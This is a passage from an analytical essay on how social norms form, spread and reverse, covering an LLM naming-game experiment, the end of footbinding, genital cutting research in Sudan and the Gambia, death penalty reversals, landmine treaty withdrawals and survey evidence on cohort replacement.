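*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) repeated the naming game with AI systems. Two agents at a time, drawn at random from a group of 24, each picked a letter from a list and gained points if they matched. Each agent was given a record of its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a group. With each of the four models tested, the group converged on a single letter, in three cases within about 15 rounds.

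The researchers then gave the agents only two letters and added committed agents that always used the letter the group had not adopted. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2, and it depended on which letter the group had started with. Individual agents had shown no significant preference between the letters at first, but groups came to favour one as their members interacted. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started with the less favoured letter abandoned it even without committed agents.

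Some of the difference in thresholds between models probably comes from the experiment's design. The 2% result came from a single agent in a group of 48, and those agents remembered three interactions instead of five, which should lower the threshold. All four models are also several generations old, and Ashery and colleagues caution that conventions about letters are much simpler than real norms about gender or race. Still, the experiment gives a reason to distrust any single threshold, because the size of the minority needed can vary widely from one convention to another.

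### Footbinding and the pledge

Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years. From the age of six to eight, a girl had her smaller toes bent under the foot and wrapped in tight bandages, and perhaps one girl in ten died. The Manchu rulers banned footbinding in 1665 and again in 1847, without success. Yet the practice mostly ended within a generation in the early twentieth century.

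Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, explains why footbinding persisted and why it ended suddenly by treating it as a convention of the marriage market. Parents who thought it useless still bound their daughters' feet, because a daughter with natural feet could not make a proper marriage. No family could stop alone, just as no Swede could safely start driving on the right before the whole country switched in 1967.

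Missionaries founded the first society against footbinding in 1874, for their converts. They borrowed the pledge from the American temperance movement and had members promise not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons was essential because it guaranteed a supply of husbands for daughters with natural feet. In Mackie's model, a society needs only enough members that they are better off marrying among themselves with natural feet than keeping the old custom. The rest of the marriage market switches later, when natural feet have become common enough that outsiders also gain by abandoning footbinding. Teaching people about the harm of footbinding lowers both the number of members a society needs and the number of people with natural feet needed for outsiders to switch.

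A church congregation may also have been a good place to begin because its members formed a tightly clustered network. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* describes an earlier experiment by Centola in which a health behaviour spread more readily through such networks than through random ones, because people heard about it from several contacts.

Western women founded a national society in 1895, and a Chinese society formed in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The new republic banned footbinding in 1912. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of females with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures presumably refer to successive groups of girls, since many women bound before 1889 were still alive in 1919. The reform lag in Tinghsien was 45 years from the first society, or 24 years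 from the national society of 1895. The first legal ban had come 209 years before organized criticism began.

The societies' members made up less than 0.1% of a population of around 400 million, so far less than a quarter of China took the pledge. Mackie answers that marriage markets were local and overlapped, so a few that abandoned footbinding could lead neighbouring ones to do the same. The anthropologist Hill Gates doubted that the societies mattered much outside the cities. Almost none of Gates's survey respondents remembered hearing any campaign against footbinding, and Gates argued that it declined as factory goods replaced the textiles that women with bound feet made at home. Mackie replied that the societies could have influenced villagers indirectly, and that urban marriage customs modernised later and more slowly. Parents still arranged 54% of city dwellers' marriages between 1900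 and 1938.

Compared with Gates's account, the convention account better explains why two imperial bans failed and why the practice ended so completely. But a fast decline is weak evidence for the convention account, because a household industry could also collapse quickly.

### Genital cutting in 45 Sudanese communities

Mackie predicted that pledges could also end female genital cutting, the removal or injury of girls' external genitals for non-medical reasons. Concern about their daughters' marriage prospects seemed to trap parents in the same way. In a small survey of Somali university students in 1980, 60% of the women wanted to abolish the practice, but 66% planned to have their daughters cut.

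In 1998 Mackie learned that villagers in Senegal, beginning in Malicounda, had devised their own pledge without knowing his theory. He wrote in a later chapter that the pledge had "succeeded unequivocally" in Malicounda and was spreading. UNICEF and other agencies adopted the idea that social norms sustain such practices. Many programmes began working towards a public declaration, at which families announce together that they will stop.

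Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, tested whether cutting follows the pattern expected of a marriage convention. Their manuscript, *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, gives the simplest version of the theory. A successful marriage adds b to a family's payoff, cutting a daughter subtracts c, and a marriage succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. If a share x of families cut, a family's expected payoff is xb − c from cutting and (1 − x)b from not cutting. The two are equal when x = (b + c)/2b. Every family does better by cutting when the share is above that level and by not cutting when it is below, so the share in a community should end up near 100% or near zero.

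If the harm of cutting is a fifth of the value of a marriage, for example, the tipping point is at 60% of families cutting, so a campaign has to persuade 40% to stop at the same time. The share who must stop is 0.5 − 0.5·c/b, where c is the harm of cutting and b is the value of a marriage. This is Andreoni's threshold, with c as the gain from change and b as the penalty.

The researchers estimated cutting rates in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents may not answer questions about cutting honestly, so photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls who were starting school. Families there nearly always put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Doctors also asked the girls whether they had been "purified", the local term for being cut.

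One community had a cutting rate of 100%. Rates in the other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap separating communities that cut from those that did not. A statistical model in which rates varied continuously fitted far better than one with two types of community. The results also did not suggest that each community contained two separate marriage markets. Separate markets should have split the scores of 2,260 adults on a test of unconscious associations into two clusters, for and against cutting, but the scores formed a single peak. Families who cut their daughters apparently lived next door to families who did not.

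Efferson and colleagues found that in every community some families said they would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice, so coordination matters to some people. But the researchers think the data rule out the simple account in which every family cuts only because the others do. Some families may cut because they think their religion requires it or because they see it as part of being a woman, and they could go on even if their neighbours stopped. The University of Zurich warned in its account of the research that public declarations might just gather the families who were already inclined to stop. But Efferson told Dewedar, a science journalist, that the team had tested no interventions and could not say which worked best.

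Defenders of the convention account can reply that the simple model treats all families as alike. In Granovetter's model of a riot, a crowd whose members have different thresholds for joining can settle at almost any level of participation. Mixed rates of cutting are therefore compatible with strong social pressure, though they make it much less likely that a modest push will lead everyone to change. Later research has also broadened the theory beyond marriage. In *Social norm coordination and readiness to change female genital cutting*, Wander and Shell-Duncan (2020) examined a version in Senegambia that attributes the persistence of cutting to heavy social penalties for uncut women.

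La Ferrara (2025) models three options instead of two: the most severe form of cutting, a milder form and none. Families differ in their private preferences and feel pressure from those who choose differently. Whether the milder form leads to ending the practice depends on those pressures. Mackie described an earlier case that fits the model's first step. Around 1969, one village in northern Sudan moved from the most severe form to a less severe one, and younger sisters then married while older ones stayed single. That supports the idea of a marriage convention, but girls in the village were still being cut.

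### What the naming game leaves out

In the naming-game experiments, a dissenter risked at most a smaller payment at the end of the session, and players lost nothing by adopting a new name once the others had. A planter in Barbados who freed his slaves, however, lost his workforce whatever other planters did. The enslaved had the most to gain from abolition, but they could not free themselves by choosing differently, because their masters and the colonial authorities used force to keep them enslaved.

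The Quakers' reform of their own sect was more like that of a pledge society, because members depended on one another's good opinion and the Yearly Meeting eventually made slaveholding grounds for expulsion. Even so, the reform took 88 years, and their example did not set off the same change in the colonies around them.

Capital punishment fits the experiments even less well, because individual citizens can't end executions by changing their own behaviour. A committed quarter of the population has to work through courts or legislatures, and its influence depends on those institutions. By contrast, a parent can stop hitting their children without waiting for other parents to stop, so there is less reason to expect a tipping point. In Sweden, approval of hitting children fell over decades without an obvious one.

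The finding most likely to apply to real reforms is that people may wait for one another even when most of them want change. Americans seem to be doing this with paddling in schools, since most of those surveyed in 2020 supported a federal ban but few thought that most adults would. Publicising such polls would be cheap to try. However, the people who saw the poll results in Andreoni's groups could change the norm themselves, while a ban on paddling needs a vote in Congress or in the states that still allow it.

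## The record of reversals

A reversal occurs when a country re-legalizes or resumes a practice it had abolished or abandoned. The Comparative Death Penalty Database lists 85 reversals involving the death penalty between 1800 and 2022. Only 13 of them were moves straight from full abolition to active use.

### How often the death penalty comes back

In more than half of the 85 reversals, a country that had kept the death penalty in law resumed executions after more than a decade without any. In another ten, a country resumed executions for wartime crimes.

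The 13 direct returns are the most serious reversals. Countries that had fully abolished the penalty account for about 20% of the database's 19,204 country-years, or roughly 3,840. Thirteen returns in 3,840 country-years is a rough risk of 0.34% per country per year. At a constant rate, the chance of a return within 50 years is 1 − (1 − 0.0034)^50, or about 16%. The 95% interval is wide, from about 9% to 25%, because there were so few returns.

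That estimate may be too low. Under the database's ten-year rule, a country that restores the death penalty long after its last execution is first classed as de facto abolitionist, and as retentionist only when it executes someone. The Philippines and The Gambia both restored the penalty this way in the 1990s, so neither should be among the 13. Subtracting the resumed executions, the wartime cases and the 13 leaves at most 19 reversals. If all 19 were returns from full abolition, the rate would be 0.83% a year, or 34% over 50 years.

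Even 16% may be too high for a country abolishing the death penalty today. Many of the early returns took place in Latin America, where several countries alternately abolished and restored the penalty as new regimes replaced the constitution. Peru abolished it in 1856, restored it in 1860 and abolished it again in 1867, under a constitution that lasted only a few months. By Amnesty's dates, only about 800 of the 3,840 abolitionist country-years fall before 1978. If ten of the 13 returns also fall before 1978, the rate since then would be about 0.1% a year, and the risk over 50 years about 5%.

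Stopping executions without changing the law is much less secure than full abolition. De facto abolitionist countries account for at most 20% of all country-years, and they resumed executions at least 43 times. That is a rate of at least 1.1% a year, more than three times the rate of direct return from full abolition. The law itself may not make the difference, since the governments most firmly against executions are also the most likely to change the law.

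### French slavery, 1794 to 1848

In 1793, French commissioners in Saint-Domingue offered freedom to the enslaved, partly because they needed soldiers against Spain and Britain. The revolutionary assembly in Paris extended abolition to all French colonies on 4 February 1794. The decree never took effect in some of them. British troops occupied Martinique that year, and when officials brought the decree to the Indian Ocean islands, planters there sent them back to France. The decree took effect in Guadeloupe, but the authorities there soon forced many freed people to keep working on the plantations.

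Peace with Britain in 1802 returned Martinique to France and let French troopships cross the Atlantic. Napoleon wanted to revive the sugar colonies, and former planters were lobbying for their property. A law of May 1802 kept slavery in the colonies where it had never stopped. A French army then defeated the Black soldiers who resisted in Guadeloupe, and slavery returned there eight years after its abolition. The army Napoleon sent to Saint-Domingue failed. Far more of the former slaves there had weapons and military experience, and they knew from events in Guadeloupe that a French victory would mean a return to slavery. They won independence as Haiti in 1804.

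Slavery lasted another 46 years in the remaining French colonies. A revolution in Paris in February 1848 brought in a government that abolished it within about two months, and France later paid the owners compensation. That republic also fell to a Bonaparte, Napoleon's nephew, who seized power in 1851 but did not restore slavery. By then Britain had freed its own slaves and the French planters had accepted compensation for theirs, so restoring slavery would have been more embarrassing than in 1802 and much harder to justify as a return of property.

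A French antislavery society was founded in 1788. Measured from then, the reform lag is six years to France's first abolition of slavery and 60 years to its last.

### The Philippine death penalty

The Philippines abolished the death penalty in its 1987 constitution, adopted after the fall of the dictator Ferdinand Marcos, but the constitution allowed Congress to restore the penalty for "compelling reasons involving heinous crimes". Fidel Ramos won the presidency in 1992 promising to restore order after a run of kidnappings and killings, and Congress brought the penalty back under this exception in December 1993. The state executed seven men in 1999 and 2000. Ramos's successor then suspended executions under pressure from the Catholic Church, and Congress abolished the penalty again in June 2006.

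The penalty was gone for six years, then back for nearly 13. Fear of crime explains why politicians wanted it back, and the wording of the constitution let them restore it easily, with an ordinary law.

In 2007, after abolishing the death penalty for the second time, the Philippines joined the UN protocol against it, which has no withdrawal clause. Ten years later the House of Representatives voted 217 to 54 to restore the penalty for drug offences, with the support of Rodrigo Duterte, a very popular president. Senators questioned whether the protocol allowed this, and the Senate never passed the bill. The protocol gave reluctant senators a reason to delay, though it may not have been decisive.

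### The Gambian ban on genital cutting

The Gambia made female genital cutting a crime in 2015. President Yahya Jammeh's ban surprised many Gambians. Somji (2025), in *Navigating the politics of backlash*, suggests that he acted more for foreign donors than for women's rights. He lost power a year later. For eight years the courts convicted no one under the law, and no one made a serious attempt to repeal it.

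In January 2023, campaigners received a tip-off about a ceremony where a cutter planned to cut eight girls and had already cut three of them. That August a court convicted her and two mothers, and ordered each to pay 15,000 dalasis (about $250) or spend a year in prison. Many people were appalled that respected older women might be jailed. A well-known imam, Abdoulie Fatty, paid the fines, and the country's Supreme Islamic Council called on the government to reconsider the ban. In March 2024 a member of parliament introduced a bill to repeal it. Four of the 47 members present opposed the bill at its second reading.

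Four months later, The Gambia's parliament rejected the proposal to reverse the ban on female genital mutilation (FGM), with 34 of 53 members voting against it. Touray (2026), in *Inside the campaign that stopped The Gambia reversing its FGM ban*, credits the campaign in which she took part. Activists called legislators, brought survivors to testify, and organised a mission to Al-Azhar University in Egypt, a leading centre of Islamic scholarship, which found that Islam does not require cutting.

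Somji, who interviewed five informants, also gives a less inspiring explanation. A committee considered the bill for three months and recommended keeping the ban. Politicians who privately opposed cutting but feared saying so could then vote for the committee's recommendation without having to state their own view. Foreign donors also threatened in private to withdraw funding. The threats may have helped, but they also gave some support to the claim, already made by the bill's supporters, that the ban was a Western imposition.

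Supporters of repealing Gambia's ban on female genital mutilation then turned to the Supreme Court, arguing that the ban violates religious and cultural freedom. Amnesty International's *Women should take the lead in the fight against FGM* (2026) dates the case to April 2025, while Somji's timeline dates it to July 2024. Hearings began in December 2025, according to AFP's *Gambia top court hears case to overturn female genital mutilation ban* (2025). The state opened its defence in July 2026, according to Manneh's *Supreme Court rejects plaintiffs' bid to expunge National Assembly records* (2026). The case was still open in early August 2026, when allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026) described it as the second attempt in two years to make cutting legal again.

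A repeal would have reversed the law more than the practice, because cutting was still common. In a 2020 survey, 73% of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone it, as had 63% of girls aged 10 to 14. Touray reports that some families now cut infants because the wounds heal sooner and are harder to detect. A one-month-old girl bled to death in August 2025, and a court acquitted three women charged over her death. Opinion has changed more than behaviour, with the share of women who wanted the practice to continue falling from 65% in 2013 to 46% in 2020.

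Somji expects that the court will uphold the ban and that the authorities will still rarely enforce it. If so, the law will survive with little enforcement, which is roughly what kept it safe until 2023. A ban's survival while it is unenforced is poor evidence that it is secure, because nobody yet has much reason to attack it.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

No country had withdrawn from the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, one of Finnemore and Sikkink's two examples of a norm cascade, before 2025. Then Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal within two months. All five border Russia, and their governments argued that they could not give up a weapon that Russia, which never joined the treaty, was using in Ukraine. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, under which a country at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends.

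The five were about 3% of the members. The treaty had lasted roughly 4,000 member-years without a withdrawal, so a forecaster in 2021 would have put a member's annual risk of leaving very close to zero. Including the five departures raises the average to only a little over 0.1%, which is no more useful, because the risk was low while Europe was fairly peaceful and then rose for a whole group of neighbours at once. Reversals, like reforms, can cluster after a common shock, so the 16% calculated for the death penalty shouldn't be read as 113 independent small risks.

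Leaving the treaty made mines legal again for these countries, but it did not by itself mean that they laid any. Leaving was also easy, since a member at peace has to give only six months' notice.

### Proposals to restore the death penalty in 2025 and 2026

News reports often mix returns, which restore the penalty where the law had removed it, with expansions, which apply it to more crimes in a country that already has it.

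| Country | Earlier position | What happened | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | Abolished for ordinary crimes, 2018 | Restored, October 2026 | Return |
| Israel | Abolished for ordinary crimes, 1954 | Law for terrorism, March 2026 | Between the two |
| Chad | Abolished for all crimes, 2020 | Commission to consider reinstatement, 2025 | Proposed return |
| Peru | Abolished for ordinary crimes, 1979 | Commission to consider reinstatement, 2025 | Proposed return |
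| Kyrgyzstan | Abolished for all crimes, 2007 | Constitutional court blocked reinstatement, 2025 | Failed return |
| Algeria, Kuwait, Maldives | In force | Moves to add drug offences, 2025 | Expansion |

Burkina Faso has gone furthest. Its new code allows the death penalty for terrorism, espionage and treason and, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso* (2026), also for killing a parent and for importing expired or banned products that kill someone. The justice minister argued that the earlier penalties did not deter terrorists, which is the exception Beccaria left open in 1764. The unanimous vote for the code is weak evidence of public opinion, because the military government took power in a 2022 coup and, according to the Associated Press, dissolved every political party earlier this year.

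This should appear in the database as a step from abolition for ordinary crimes to de facto abolition, because the country has executed nobody for decades. That is one of the smallest reversals the database can record, but an execution would make it much larger.

Israel is harder to classify. Its 2026 law looks like an expansion of the death penalty, because Israel had kept the penalty for exceptional crimes such as genocide and treason. But the law applies to terrorist killings, which are also murders, and Israel had abolished the penalty for murder 72 years earlier, so the law can also be counted as a reversal.

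The commissions in Chad and Peru, which the Death Penalty Information Center lists among the moves of 2025, are only a first step. Bringing back the death penalty would be a more significant reversal in Chad, which had abolished it completely, than in Peru, which still has it for treason in wartime and for terrorism. Peru would also probably have to leave the American Convention on Human Rights first, because the convention forbids members to re-establish the penalty once they have abolished it.

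Kyrgyzstan fully abolished the death penalty in 2007 and joined the UN protocol against it in 2010. The president later wanted to restore the penalty, but the constitutional court declared the attempt unconstitutional.

None of these cases is a completed return from full abolition. At a rate of 0.34% a year, about one such return would be expected every two and a half years among the 113 countries that had fully abolished the penalty, so two years without one is not surprising. Both completed changes happened in countries that had only partly abolished it. In the same period, other countries reduced the number of offences punishable by death. Vietnam abolished the penalty for eight offences in 2025 and The Gambia for murder and treason, according to Davis Vanguard's *Global Executions Surge to 44-Year High, Amnesty International Warns*. The Gambia had abolished the penalty in 1993, restored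 it under Jammeh in 1995 and executed nine prisoners in 2012.

Japan, Taiwan, South Sudan and the United Arab Emirates resumed executions in 2025 after breaks of only a few years. None of these countries had ever met the ten-year test for de facto abolition, so the resumptions were not reversals of abolition.

### Whether norms can die

Political scientists disagree about how to describe such setbacks. In the 1990s they mostly studied how norms arise and spread. By 2013, when Deitelhoff published *Things We Lost in the Fire*, some were describing the ban on torture as eroding and the norm against using mercenaries as already dead.

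The case for norm death rests mainly on states' behaviour. Ryder McKeown argued in 2009 that the ban on torture was dying slowly, because the United States had narrowed the definition of torture and made exceptions for its interrogations after 2001. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn pointed to mercenaries and to unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning. Their later paper, *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), used six case studies to examine when a successful challenge abolishes a norm and when it only limits it. They found that states challenge a norm by breaking it when the norm is not part of a system of international negotiation. The landmine withdrawals fit this quite well, since the treaty allowed withdrawal and the five governments withdrew openly before laying any mines.

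In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) re-examine the claim that the norms on torture, mercenaries and submarines, and the duty to declare war, have died. They conclude that each instead changed, became obsolete or was replaced by another norm. The duty to declare war, for instance, matters less now that the UN Charter forbids most wars. They object that the idea of norm death treats each norm as separate, when norms are parts of larger structures that help them recover. They also object to using compliance as the main sign of a norm's strength, because a norm can survive a great deal of disobedience.

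García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, takes an intermediate position. She adds regression as a fourth stage to Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle of norms, and argues that people go on contesting norms even after internalising them. But she explains regression much as Percy and Sandholtz explain change, through obsolescence, alteration or replacement.

Much of this dispute is about definitions. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) observes that judgements of how robust a norm is vary widely with the concepts behind them. Percy and Sandholtz take "die" to mean "cease to exist in any form", and almost no norm does. By that definition, the norm against slavery survived 1802, because it persisted in London, in Haiti and among some people in France. But planters in Guadeloupe held slaves for another 46 years, and any measure of reform lag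 has to include those years.

Their argument is more useful as a prediction that a norm people have broken will tend to recover, and some cases support it. President Obama banned the disputed interrogation methods in January 2009, the year McKeown's article came out. The Philippines abolished the death penalty again 13 years after restoring it. But France took nearly half a century to abolish slavery again, so the prediction is of little use without some idea of how long recovery takes.

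### End dates that may not last

Each reversal gives a practice more than one end date. A researcher can measure the time to the first abolition, which makes reform look fast, or to the latest one, which hides the earlier failures and may itself be temporary. A researcher can also count an abolition only after it has lasted a minimum period, as the database does by requiring ten years without executions.

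Requiring a reform to last ten years before counting it would have excluded most of the reversals here. Peru's first abolition of the death penalty lasted four years, the Philippines' six and The Gambia's two. France's abolition of slavery in Guadeloupe and Burkina Faso's 2018 reform each lasted eight. The rule would not have excluded Colombia, which restored the death penalty after 23 years, or the countries that left the landmine treaty after 13 to 22 years. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, but they suggest that the risk of reversal is highest in the first decade. If so, assuming a constant rate overstates the risk for Portugal and understates it for Chad.

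Reversals also affect the share of countries where a reform eventually holds. If countries with the death penalty abolish it at a rate a, and countries without it bring it back at a rate r, the share without it settles at a/(a + r). At the recent abolition rate of 1.1% a year, that share is 76% with a return rate of 0.34% and 92% with a return rate of 0.1%. Both are well above today's 57% but below 100%. The formula assumes that all countries face the same rates, which they don't, but any steady rate of return means that some countries will have the penalty at any given time.

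None of these figures includes practices that came back under another name, as slavery partly did in Alabama and India.

Abolition seems to have held best where it was hard to undo or where few powerful people still wanted to undo it. In Haiti, it held because the former slaves had an army. Brazil's monarchy fell in 1889, a year after it had freed the last slaves and angered many planters, but the new republic did not restore slavery, and the coffee planters were by then hiring European immigrants. Legal obstacles helped prevent the return of the death penalty in Kyrgyzstan and perhaps in the Philippines after 2007. Such obstacles work only while a government obeys its courts and treaties, which a military government that has dissolved every party is less likely to do.

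## Opinion surveys: changed minds or new generations

Public opinion about a practice can shift because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Sociologists call the second process cohort replacement. Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, describes this process as inherently slow because births and deaths limit its speed.

If nobody changes their mind, public opinion can shift only as fast as new adults replace those who die. In a steady population where people live for about 60 years after reaching adulthood, new adults replace about one adult in 60, or 1.7%, each year. Even if everyone who died opposed a reform and every new adult supported it, support would rise by only 1.7 percentage points a year. With a more realistic 30-point gap in support between the two groups, it would rise by about 0.5 points a year and take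 about 40 years to go from 30% to 50%.

### Splitting a change into two parts

Suppose pollsters ask a country's adults about a reform in 1980 and again in 2000, and sort the answers by year of birth.

| Group | Share of adults, 1980 | Support, 1980 | Share of adults, 2000 | Support, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born before 1950 | 60% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Born in 1950 or later | 40% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
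| All adults | 100% | 32% | 100% | 51% |

Support rose by 19 points. The contribution from changed minds is the change in each group's support multiplied by the group's average share of the population. That gives 10 × 45% = 4.5 points for the older group and 10 × 55% = 5.5 for the younger, or 10 in total. The contribution from replacement is the change in each group's share multiplied by its average support. The older group's share fell by 30 points, which lowered total support by 30 × 25% = 7.5 points, and the younger group's share rose by 30, which raised it by 30 × 55% = 16.5. Replacement therefore contributed 9 points.

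If group i has share sᵢ and support pᵢ, the total change in support is Σ s̄ᵢ·Δpᵢ + Σ p̄ᵢ·Δsᵢ, where a bar means the average of the two surveys and Δ means the change between them.

Researchers have to define the groups by birth year, since people move from one age bracket to the next. Wide groups also hide some generational replacement. The younger group in 2000 includes people who were children in 1980, and if they are more favourable than the rest of the group, their arrival looks like a change of mind. Researchers therefore use single birth years when they can.

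### Views of same-sex relationships

The General Social Survey (GSS) has asked American adults since 1973 whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. In *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) used a linear version of the method above to split this rise into change within generations and change from newer generations replacing older ones. They estimated how much acceptance changes with each survey year and with each year of birth. Multiplying the first estimate by the length of the period gives the change within generations, and multiplying the second by the rise in the average birth year gives the change from replacement.

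Over the whole period, changed minds account for 27.2 points and replacement for 17.4. The parts don't add up exactly to the total because opinion did not move in straight lines. The balance between them varied greatly over time.

| Period | Changed minds, points | Replacement, points | Changed minds per year | Replacement per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
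| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 | +1.3 | +0.5 |

Generational replacement was fairly steady throughout. Until 1991 it had almost no visible effect, because people within each generation were becoming less accepting about as fast as replacement was raising acceptance. Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest that people grew less tolerant as they aged. The method can't separate the effects of ageing from those of the times, but ageing is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the same people became more accepting after 1991 as they continued to age.

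The replacement figures also depend on what counts as a generational difference. When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for changes in education, religious attendance, political views and other population characteristics, the replacement effect for the whole period fell by 46%.

Inglehart's *Cultural Evolution* describes a similar sequence for gay rights and gender equality in rich countries. Younger generations slowly replaced older ones until the new norms looked dominant, and then pressure to conform pushed opinion in the same direction. The American figures fit this loosely, but acceptance was still below 16% when people began to change their minds around 1990, so the new norm can hardly have looked dominant.

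### Asking the same people again

Most surveys question different people each time, so they show changes in a generation's average but not in any one person. In a panel survey, researchers question the same people each time. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey 2020) uses General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014, in which people answered the same questions three times, about two years apart.

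Interviewing the same people three times can help separate lasting changes of mind from passing moods and careless answers. If someone changed their mind between the first and second interviews, their third answer should match the second. If the change was noise, the third answer is equally likely to match the first or the second. For example, 2,259 people were asked three times whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion, and 257 of them switched answers between the first two interviews. By chance, about 129 of those 257 would have given their new answer again in the third interview, and 147 did.

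Kiley and Vaisey treat the difference of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. The number of people who really changed is probably about twice that, or 37, because half of them would already be among the 129 expected by chance. That is still less than 2% of the sample.

Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 attitudes and behaviours and found no sign of lasting change in 75 of them, including many about abortion, race, gender and civil liberties. On some of the others, such as whether most people can be trusted, only adults aged 30 or younger made lasting changes. All six questions on gay rights, however, showed lasting change, which Kiley and Vaisey attribute to the prominence of the issue during those years.

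A second method gave a similar result. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analysed the three panels separately, giving 536 combinations of question and panel. A model of settled views fitted best in 71% of them and a model of lasting change in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

These results are good evidence that few adults change their minds on a given question within four years. They are weaker evidence about moral change over decades, because small changes can add up if they go the same way. If all 37 people in the abortion example had moved in one direction, support would have shifted by 1.6 points in two years, faster than replacement alone changed views of same-sex relationships. The 2020 method also doesn't count a shift that moves everyone equally, which a successful moral campaign might produce.

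Longer panels allow more time for people to change. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels and finds that adults do change, though not by much compared with the lasting differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* measures how much people change across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, and finds that personal change is common but generally small. The two sides of this dispute therefore disagree less than they first appear to.

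Comparisons between generations also suggest that replacement matters on most subjects. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout 2022) examined 283 GSS variables from 1972 to 2018 and found that differences between generations exceeded changes within them for 195, or 69%. Americans born in the 1980s and 1990s were more liberal than those born before 1930 on 60% of the variables and more conservative on 5%. The 69% probably overstates how much of the change came from replacement, because the generations in the data span 118 birth years while the surveys span only 46 years. Much of the difference between the oldest and youngest generations therefore had no time to affect the national average.

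New generations may matter most for opinions on subjects that people avoid discussing. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, compared answers to 56 questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. They tested how well birth year alone predicted a person's opinion, and how much the prediction improved when each generation's average could change over time. It improved less for sensitive subjects. One possible reason is that people who never talk about a subject don't find out that others have changed their minds. That would help explain why coming out mattered so much for gay rights, if it made a sensitive subject easier to discuss.

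### Two kinds of marriage

According to Gallup (2026), support for legal recognition of same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 54% in July 2013, or about 1.6 points a year. Generational replacement could barely produce a rise that fast even if every new adult were in favour and everyone who died were opposed. In *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, Lee and Mutz (2018) followed a national panel from 2008 to 2016 and also considered the change too fast for replacement to be the only cause.

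The speed was less unusual than many people thought at the time. Mother Jones' *Chart of the Day* reports that white Americans' approval of interracial marriage rose by 28 points between 1978 and 1997, or 1.5 points a year. The choice of years makes the rise look a little faster, because approval among all adults jumped from 48% to 64% between the last two polls of that period. But Gallup's *In U.S., 87% Approve of Black-White Marriage, vs. 4% in 1958* (2013) describes a roughly steady rise of 83 points over 55 years, which is also 1.5 points a year.

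Many people must have changed their minds about interracial marriage too. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that 91% of Americans aged 50 and over approved in 2021. Those people were at least 20 in 1991, when approval was 64% among adults under 30 and lower in every older group. So approval in this group rose by at least 27 points in 30 years, unless opponents died or left the country at a much higher rate than supporters.

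Majority approval came after legalisation for interracial marriage but before it for same-sex marriage. The Supreme Court legalised interracial marriage nationwide in 1967, and a year later only 20% of Americans approved of it. Approval did not reach a majority until 1997. Same-sex marriage had majority support in every Gallup poll from late 2012 onwards, nearly three years before the national ruling of 2015. Using majority approval instead of legalisation as the end point would therefore make the measured lag 30 years longer for interracial marriage and slightly shorter for same-sex marriage.

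### Falling support since 2023

Support for same-sex marriage peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023 and has fallen in every poll since, to 65% in May 2026. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) describe this as a flattening after more than two decades of growth, and note that support continues to decline among Republicans. Republican support fell from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 37%, according to Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026). Some of that drop could be due to changes in who identifies as Republican.

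Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so a six-point fall between two of them is only just larger than chance would explain. Three falls in a row make a real decline more likely. If the decline is real, it must come mainly from people changing their minds. In 2026, 78% of adults under 35 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over, so the replacement of older generations by younger ones should have raised support by about a point since 2023.

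On a related question, older Americans are now more supportive than younger ones. PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* reports that between 2015 and 2025, support for laws protecting LGBTQ people from discrimination fell from 80% to 70% among people aged 18 to 29 and rose from 61% to 74% among those aged 65 and over. Nearly everyone in the younger group in 2025 was under 18 in 2015, so the fall mostly reflects new adults who are less supportive than their predecessors were. If they stay less supportive, generational replacement will start to reduce overall support.

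Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, found a similar reversal in 2.5 million Americans' responses on a website that tests for bias. Bias had declined or held steady on most topics from 2007 to 2020, and the researchers had forecast no general reversal. But from 2021 to 2024 it increased on all seven topics tested, including race, sexuality and disability, and it increased more among younger people. The researchers weighted the data to keep the mix of ages, races and political views constant, but they couldn't correct for every change in who volunteered.

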